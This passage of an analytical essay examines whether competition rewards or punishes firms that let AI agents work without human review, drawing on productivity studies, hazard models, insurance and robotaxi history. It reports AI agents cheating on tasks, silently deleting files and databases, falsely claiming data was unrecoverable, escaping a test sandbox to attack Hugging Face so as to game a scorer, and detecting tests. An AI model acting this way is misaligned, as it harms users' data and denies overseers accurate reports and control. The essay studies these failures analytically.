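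A government backstop with a 2% yearly chance of paying $50 billion costs taxpayers $1 billion a year on average, even if decades pass without a claim. Allen overlooks this expected cost in arguing that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, much as a careless investor overlooks a hidden tail risk. To estimate such costs, AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government ask insurers what hypothetical AI catastrophes would cost, as it already does for terrorism.

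For cyberattacks, FDD recommends a federal program that caps the government's liability and lets it recover its money afterwards. Who repays the money affects market selection, because a surcharge on all policyholders would make the supervised firm help pay for its autonomous rivals' failure.

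## How often does autonomous AI fail severely, and what happens to the firms?

In the two-firm example, the autonomous firm grows six points faster in ordinary years and faces a 2% hazard of unspecified severity. Real values are hard to find, which is also why insurers struggle to price the risk. The best evidence on the gain comes from programming, where companies keep detailed records of who changed what. Evidence on the hazard is much worse, and evidence on severity consists mostly of individual cases.

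### What companies gain

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers by counting their pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

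AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

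The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, but the company was making 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. If each change carried the same tiny chance of disaster as before, the yearly risk of disaster roughly tripled. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals misses defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Human review didn't keep up with the growth in volume. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no other person reviewed had grown roughly ninefold. People approved about half of all changes without commenting. The company had moved partway from supervised to autonomous operation, mainly because its reviewers had too much to read.

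Other organizations show a milder version of this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line of code than in early 2024, whether or not AI had helped write it.

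AI tools have raised coding activity more than they have raised software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180% gain led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

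The step from 140% to 180%, about 17% more coding activity, is the closest of these figures to the gain from autonomy itself. If it shrinks between coding and release in the same proportion as the whole gain does, measured on a logarithmic scale, it yields only about 4% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that firms can't easily make up for scarce human work with more AI work. This could strengthen the case for autonomy, because the gains are small while people remain in the process, and a firm that could do without them might gain a great deal. It could also weaken the case, because some of those people decide what to build or find out what customers want, and ending review would not replace them.

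None of these figures is a growth rate. The autonomous firm with $100 million in capital needs an extra $6 million of profit a year to grow by 10% instead of 4%. A software company of that size that spends $60 million a year on programmers could make that much by cutting this spending by a tenth, as long as competition didn't force it to pass the saving on to customers. An extra six percentage points of growth therefore seems possible for some firms, but neither study measures profits. The tools in both studies also date from before the summer of 2026, and the gains are probably larger with current models.

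### Cheating rates in tests

The security startup Gray Swan publishes the clearest comparison of how often AI agents misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
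| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A real company might lose a morning's work that way, or something irreplaceable.

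A cheating rate is therefore only one part of a hazard. Suppose a firm's agents do *n* tasks a year, cheat on each with probability *c*, and cause a severe failure with probability *d* each time they cheat. If the tasks are independent, the yearly hazard from cheating is

h = 1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ.

If the firm's AI does 100,000 tasks a year and cheats on 0.8% of them, it cheats about 800 times a year. The yearly hazard of a severe failure is then 2% if about one cheat in 40,000 ends in one. If that fraction, *d*, stays the same, a cheating rate of 8% raises the hazard to 18%, and a rate of 62.8% raises it to 79%.

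These hazards are only illustrations, because nobody knows *d*. It depends mostly on what the firm lets its agents access. An agent that can only draft documents may cheat every day without ruining anyone, while one that can move money or delete backups could ruin the firm in a single day. Gray Swan designs its scenarios to reveal cheating, so *c* may be lower in ordinary work. But the formula leaves out failures that don't involve cheating, such as the trading program error that nearly destroyed Knight Capital.

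The ranking of models depends on which danger is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agent reads, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

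*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in every one of the institute's own capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models took shortcuts or prohibited actions. These results make it hard to blame the cheating on one company's test design, but they don't show how often it causes losses.

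### Why nobody knows the yearly hazard

There is no reliable estimate of the yearly risk of severe failure for a firm that lets AI systems act without review. Calculating one would require dividing the number of severe failures by the number of firm-years of use, but the count of failures is incomplete and nobody records how many firms use AI this way.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. It classes 622 as destructive and 121 as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. The title also shows that the project already considers the problem serious.

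Suppose each of the 121 severe reports came from a different firm. The hazard would then be about 0.012% a year if firms had used agents for a million firm-years in total, or about 1.2% a year if they had used them for 10,000. These rates could be far too low, since many companies have good reasons not to publicize their own severe failures. They could also be far too high as estimates of ruin, because irreversible harm to one project seldom destroys a firm.

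AI developers have better records of their own agents, but they don't publish everything. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The suit also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Even a full list would cover only one company, and it wouldn't give a rate without the number of test runs.

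### Deleted databases

In April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's entire production database and the backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

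The failure could easily have put PocketOS out of business. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and tightened its rules on deletion. PocketOS survived because Railway could still reach files that Railway's own staff had thought were gone, and it might not have survived the same mistake with a different provider.

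In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Two months later, Replit raised $250 million at a valuation of about $3 billion.

In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours in part of China after the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions instead of the AI, but it began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The Financial Times reported the outage two months after it happened.

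In all of these cases, the firm survived and kept using or selling AI agents. But well-known failures are a biased sample, since a two-person company that lost everything might close without telling anyone. Some of the losses also fell on customers, who had not chosen the agent and probably didn't know about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented failure of autonomous agents so far happened in July 2026, when the AI developer OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

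OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, which the test's designers hadn't intended. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details from the report.

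OpenAI didn't notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A firm can evidently have a severe failure of this kind without knowing it, so even its own records of past failures are less reliable.

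The direct damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer models or data. The legal cost may be larger. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and endangered it by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the allegedly illegal practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

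The suit also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message to a consumer as a separate violation. Counting this way, they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million over its marketing of surgical mesh. The severity of OpenAI's failure therefore depends largely on how violations are counted, which no court had settled by early December.

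OpenAI has so far survived the break-in and still runs autonomous agents. In response, it tightened the isolation of its test environments and increased its monitoring. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a natural test of how severe failures affect competing AI firms. Several companies tried them at about the same time, and two of them each had a serious accident that took their cars off the road. Unlike most firms that use AI agents, these companies also record how much they use the AI, in miles driven.

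In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching a video on a phone. Uber had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. Its cars had driven about 3 million miles in autonomous mode. At the national death rate, human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance, so the accident was real evidence against Uber's system, although it was only one event.

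Uber stopped its road tests for nine months. A year after the fatal crash, investors valued its self-driving unit at $7.25 billion. In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut its income, Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company. Uber's customers in several cities can now ride in driverless cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

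Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, fell much faster. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

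The fines came to only about $2 million. But Cruise couldn't earn money from taxis it wasn't allowed to run, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost and growing competition. Both ways of leaving the market probably played a part, since the accident took Cruise off the road while Waymo moved further ahead. GM remained profitable and moved some of Cruise's engineers to work on automated driving for cars it sells to the public.

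Waymo kept its permits and expanded. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, and its researchers reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Deaths are still too rare to compare well, because human drivers would average only about 1.5 deaths over that distance. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Within days, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

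In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman. That was less than two weeks of Tesla's 2024 profit. About six weeks before the verdict, Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. In January 2026, it began offering some rides without an employee in the car.

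The accidents helped push Cruise out of the business and set back Uber's unit, but driverless taxis became far more common. If this was selection, it favored Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously than Cruise, rather than firms that kept human drivers. Four companies are too few to show whether Waymo succeeded because of caution, luck or Alphabet's money.

The robotaxi companies also differ from the autonomous firm because they lost money in ordinary years and depended on owners who were willing to keep funding them, so an accident could end them by changing the owners' minds. A company that earns more every year because it has dropped human review needs much less patience from its owners. Cruise lost its permits because a regulator stopped the whole fleet after one car's accident, not because customers left or its capital ran out. Few other businesses that use AI agents need a permit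 that a regulator can suspend.

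## Would autonomous AI operation be selected against?

Without such permits, stopping a reckless firm is usually left to its customers, lenders, insurers and competitors. Some writers expect these groups to stop it. Others expect competition to reward firms that hand control to AI, or expect firms to compromise by having people review only some of the AI's work.

### Will markets punish reckless firms?

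The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to the car. For decades, people thought of car safety as the driver's responsibility. Cars had been common for a long time before people began to hold manufacturers responsible. After that, it no longer made business sense to build very unsafe cars.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how competition could make firms careful. Several travel agencies, for example, might use the same supplier's AI model to answer customers, and each agency pays when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. Suppose two firms sell very similar products, and their costs are half the highest price anyone would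 pay. If fewer accidents cut one firm's costs by 10%, Tsoy's formula implies that its profit rises by about 40% and its rival's falls by about 16%. The supplier, however, may spend too little on safety because it has to share the benefits with its customers.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller errors and leaves out catastrophes. This omission matters because any cut in costs raises profit under the same formula. A firm that saves 10% by ending human review also gains 40% in profit every year until a catastrophe occurs.

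The economist Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes a kind of discipline that works through wages. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. An agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unwanted task. It stops diverting capacity when

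m × Π′ = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Here *b* is the diverted capacity, Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. The constants ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent values its score.

When agents divert a lot of capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so Π′ rises and agents divert less. But diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which lowers *m* and makes useful work less attractive. If Π′ stays the same, a 2% chance of losing everything (*m* = 0.98) raises b₀ + *b* by about 2%, and a 20% chance raises it by 25%. This feedback can produce two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

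Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured these quantities. The model's firms are also identical, so it can't show careful firms replacing careless ones.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurers could also push firms to reduce AI risks, and that large, unpredictable losses usually give rise to insurance markets. It says an AI insurance market first needs legal, regulatory and scientific changes. Many insurers have since moved to exclude AI from their coverage.

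*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the most direct argument from tail risk, and it suggests that a company that cares only about surviving may take less care rather than more. For many companies developing advanced AI, the most obvious threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, because a start-up that falls behind can lose its investors within a year or two. Liability for a rare disaster is a much more distant threat. A manager who expects displacement to come before ruin may therefore do less to prevent a disaster.

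### Will competition reward handing over control?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection will favor autonomous AI operation. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. In the paper's scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, but companies remove the checks after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose out to their competitors.

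The story of how checks disappear is plausible. With a 2% yearly hazard, a firm has a 94% chance of going three years without a severe failure, so most firms could cite a clean record to justify ending review. Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker rules, such as those whose only rule about the law is not to get caught breaking it, to do better because they have more options. But some of those options can ruin the firm. If fatal failures hit firms independently and the yearly hazard is above about 5.5%, autonomous firms in the two-firm example lose market share even if the survivors look successful.

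Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that AI seizes power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, think and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens, and people may permanently lose influence over the institutions they depend on.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI is developing more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. They argue that people choose which systems to keep and copy, and can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile dogs. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral" and reproduces without people. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a later exchange with three biologists and AI scholars who had warned about "evolvable AI"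 in a scientific journal. Domestication offers limited protection against rare losses, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and a dog that bites very rarely would pass as docile.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AIs would collude against people and expects many separately owned systems to keep each other in check. But competing firms can each drop human review without collusion. Decentralized AI might even help this practice spread, because firms that use different systems are less likely to fail together.

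*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI's goals match ours, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That seems right where AI is safer than people, as Waymo's cars appear to be, and in those cases nobody should want markets to select against autonomy. The post also raises the question of whether society could deal with problems as they emerge. Society probably could if failures were small and frequent, but a rare catastrophe may give no useful warning.

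How quickly this will happen is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the adoption of advanced AI, perhaps for decades, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. However, that use includes things like asking a chatbot for a recipe, which is much less risky than letting it run a business.

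*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A severe failure could interrupt that progress, as the Three Mile Island accident interrupted progress in nuclear power.

### How much oversight is worth paying for?

A firm doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, show how it could look for the best level in between. They write the expected loss from one decision as

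P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

The first factor is the chance that the AI makes an error. The second is the chance that the error causes harm, given the level of automation *A*, and the third is the average size of the harm. The worst of three scores sets *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. The scores cover who makes the decision, how easily people can override it and how quickly they notice errors.

The best level of automation minimizes the sum of the AI's running cost, the cost of oversight, and the expected loss. At that level, a little more automation would save as much as it would add to the expected loss. Firms should automate less when errors are more common or more damaging.

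In the two-firm example, suppose a firm has $100 million in capital, would spend $6 million a year to review everything, and would lose 95% of its capital in a severe failure. The firm drops its slowest reviews first and keeps checking the most dangerous actions longest. Let the yearly cost of review be $6 million × (1 − A)² and the yearly hazard of a severe failure be 2% × A².

| Automation level | Review cost | Expected loss | Total yearly cost | Long-run growth rate |
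|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full review) | $6.0 million | $0 | $6.0 million | 0.039 |
| 0.47 | $1.7 million | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | 0.066 |
| 0.76 | $0.3 million | $1.1 million | $1.4 million | 0.056 |
| 1 (no review) | $0 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | 0.033 |

Average cost is lowest at an automation level of about 0.76, but the firm's capital grows fastest at about 0.47. Because Srivastava and Sah's method minimizes average cost, it leaves too little oversight for a firm that reinvests its profits and could lose nearly everything. Still, capital grows faster at either level than with full review or no review. If a firm can concentrate review on the dangerous actions, competition should favor partial oversight over either extreme.

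Real numbers for the formula are hard to find. Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital's trading failure and infer that the faulty software release had a 98% chance of failing. But they get this figure by treating the loss that happened as if it were the average loss, which would make almost any bet that lost look as if it had been certain to lose. Their estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the loss from $440 million to about $74 million also depends on an assumed chance of stopping the error.

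Even a firm that knows the risks will automate too much if it is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it would owe). Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, conclude that as firms' liability approaches zero, their spending on checking falls to the minimum.

### Does partial oversight last?

Even if a firm chooses the right amount of review, the quality of that review may decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can read them, and users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. People who rely on AI for long periods may also lose the skills they need to judge its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the operators of a more reliable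 system have had less practice when it fails.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers count a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything will teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

Some of the evidence for lost skills comes from small or early studies. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act. This difference seems important, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

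A firm can also measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and separating reviewers from those who benefit when the work is approved. Planted errors seem especially useful for rare dangers, because a firm can test its reviewers every week instead of waiting decades for a real failure.

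The two-firm example has so far assumed that the supervised firm's reviewers catch every severe failure. Suppose instead that the firm does the same dangerous work as the autonomous firm and its reviewers miss one severe failure in ten, so its hazard is 0.2% a year. The supervised firm then grows faster in the long run only if a failure destroys more than about 95% of a firm's capital, compared with 93% when review is perfect. If reviewers miss half, the threshold is 99.6%. A firm that lets its reviewers become inattentive still pays most of the cost of caution but gets little of the benefit.

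Replacing those people with AI reviewers may not help much. An AI reviewer that misses one dangerous error in ten cuts a 2% hazard to 0.2% if its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. But if half of the agent's dangerous errors come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the hazard falls only to 1.1%. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of checking creates false confidence, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

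Laws can require oversight, but they can't easily ensure that it works. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear risk that reviewers will rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that many agents may not count as high-risk, and that legislators have delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

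### When many firms use the same model

A few suppliers provide the AI models that many firms build on, so one flaw could cause failures at all of those firms. Reed and colleagues add that nobody in this supply chain sees the whole risk. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and those customers may never hear about the weaknesses. Some dangers appear only when one company's software interacts with another's.

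Reliance on shared models is a greater threat to individual firms than to the survival of autonomous operation as a practice. Suppose half of autonomous firms' capital depends on one model, 30% on a second and 20% on a third, and each model has a separate 2% yearly chance of a flaw that destroys every firm using it. If the surviving firms divide themselves among three models again after each failure, autonomous capital grows at a long-run rate of about 0.07, well above the supervised firms' 0.039. This estimate ignores the roughly 1 in 125,000 yearly chance that all three models fail at once. Autonomous capital grows more slowly than supervised capital only if more than about 94% of it depends on the same model.

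Hendrycks likewise expects variety to make a population of AI systems more resilient, as planting several kinds of seed protects a farmer from disease. But different models may share a flaw if their developers used similar data and methods. A disaster that destroyed half of the autonomous firms would also be terrible for their customers, even if autonomous operation later recovered.

### A hazard that changes with every release

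A new model can change the hazard of severe failure for every firm that adopts it. If better models halve the hazard each year, starting from 2%, an autonomous firm has about a 96% chance of never having a severe failure. Even if halving takes five years, the chance is 86%. Most reckless early adopters would then survive because the technology improved before they had a severe failure, and they would keep the market share they had gained.

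The hazard can also rise if firms give safer models more power. An agent that makes a tenth as many dangerous errors per task is no safer overall if the firm gives it ten times as many tasks, and it is more dangerous if the firm also lets it move money. If the hazard starts at 2% and doubles every year, an autonomous firm has a 94% chance of avoiding failure for two years but only about a 49% chance of avoiding it for five.

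Good results in one place may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version with improved models and tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

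Tests before release would help firms notice a rising hazard, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested. Their behavior in tests may therefore not show how they will behave after release.

Firms can adopt autonomy faster than most risky practices. Opening a chemical plant takes years, but a firm that already uses AI agents can let them act without approval by changing a setting, and its competitors can copy it the same week. A supplier can also send a safety fix to all its customers overnight, so good practices can spread just as fast.

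Going back to human review is slower. Catalini and colleagues point out that people learn to check expert work by doing simpler work first. If AI takes over the junior jobs, the next generation of reviewers never gets that experience. A firm that decides to restore human review after a failure might then find that nobody is qualified to do it.

### Failures that harm everyone

Market selection favors careful firms because they gain when reckless firms fail. If a failure does the same damage to every firm, the careful ones gain nothing. For example, if a catastrophe destroys 30% of every firm's capital, autonomous and supervised firms keep the same relative sizes, and autonomous firms still grow faster in ordinary years. The catastrophe's likelihood and severity therefore don't affect which kind of firm wins.

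Individual firms also have very little reason to prevent such an event. Suppose 1,000 autonomous firms, each with $100 million, together create a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all of them and do another $10 trillion of damage. If each firm contributes equally to the risk, one that restores full review lowers the probability by 0.002 percentage points. The review costs the firm $6 million a year and reduces its own expected loss by only $2,000 a year, while reducing everyone else's by about $200 million.

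Pinter's model includes this problem, because investors in AI take the risk of a common disaster as given. In its simplest version, under certain conditions, people would be better off if all firms cut their AI capacity slightly. But in an example with two industries, a charge on AI capacity helps in one and does harm in the other. A coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can also help, but no firm has much reason to make it alone.

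In the extreme case, a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ends human control. No firms are left to select among, and nobody can learn from the result, sue the firm responsible or collect on an insurance policy. Anyone who looks at the historical record will find no such event, however likely it was. Near misses and smaller accidents can still provide some evidence about the danger, but protection has to come from those who act beforehand, such as governments or firms that agree on common limits.

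### When selection works against autonomy

The table uses figures from the two-firm example where they are available. "Tolerated" means that autonomous and supervised firms both stay in the market.

| Condition | Effect on autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal failures hit firms separately, with a yearly hazard above about 5.5% | Selected against | Failures destroy autonomous capital faster than its extra growth replaces it |
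| Firms must insure all the harm they cause, and it exceeds three times their capital | Selected against | Fair premiums push ordinary growth below 4% |
| One flaw can destroy about 94% or more of autonomous capital, at a 2% hazard | Selected against, if careful firms last long enough | Supervised firms take over after the failure |
| Firms can review the most dangerous actions cheaply, and reviewers stay attentive | Partial autonomy favored over full autonomy | Firms keep most of the savings and avoid most of the failures |
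| Some customers insist on human review | Tolerated | Supervised firms keep a niche |
| Autonomous firms' ordinary growth falls to about 6.1% as the practice spreads, with separate fatal failures at a 2% hazard | Tolerated | Both kinds of firm grow equally fast |
| New adopters replace the firms that fail | Tolerated | Failures remove firms but not the practice |
| The hazard is 2%, and failures destroy less than 93% of a firm's capital | Favored | Autonomous firms grow faster even after counting their losses |
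| Most of the harm falls on people the firm can't or needn't compensate | Favored | The firm keeps the savings and others bear the loss |
| Better models lower the hazard quickly | Favored | Most early adopters never have a severe failure |
| Careful firms leave or drop review before the first failure | Favored | No careful competitor is left to benefit |
| A catastrophe would hurt all firms equally | Favored until it happens | Careful firms pay for review but suffer the same loss |
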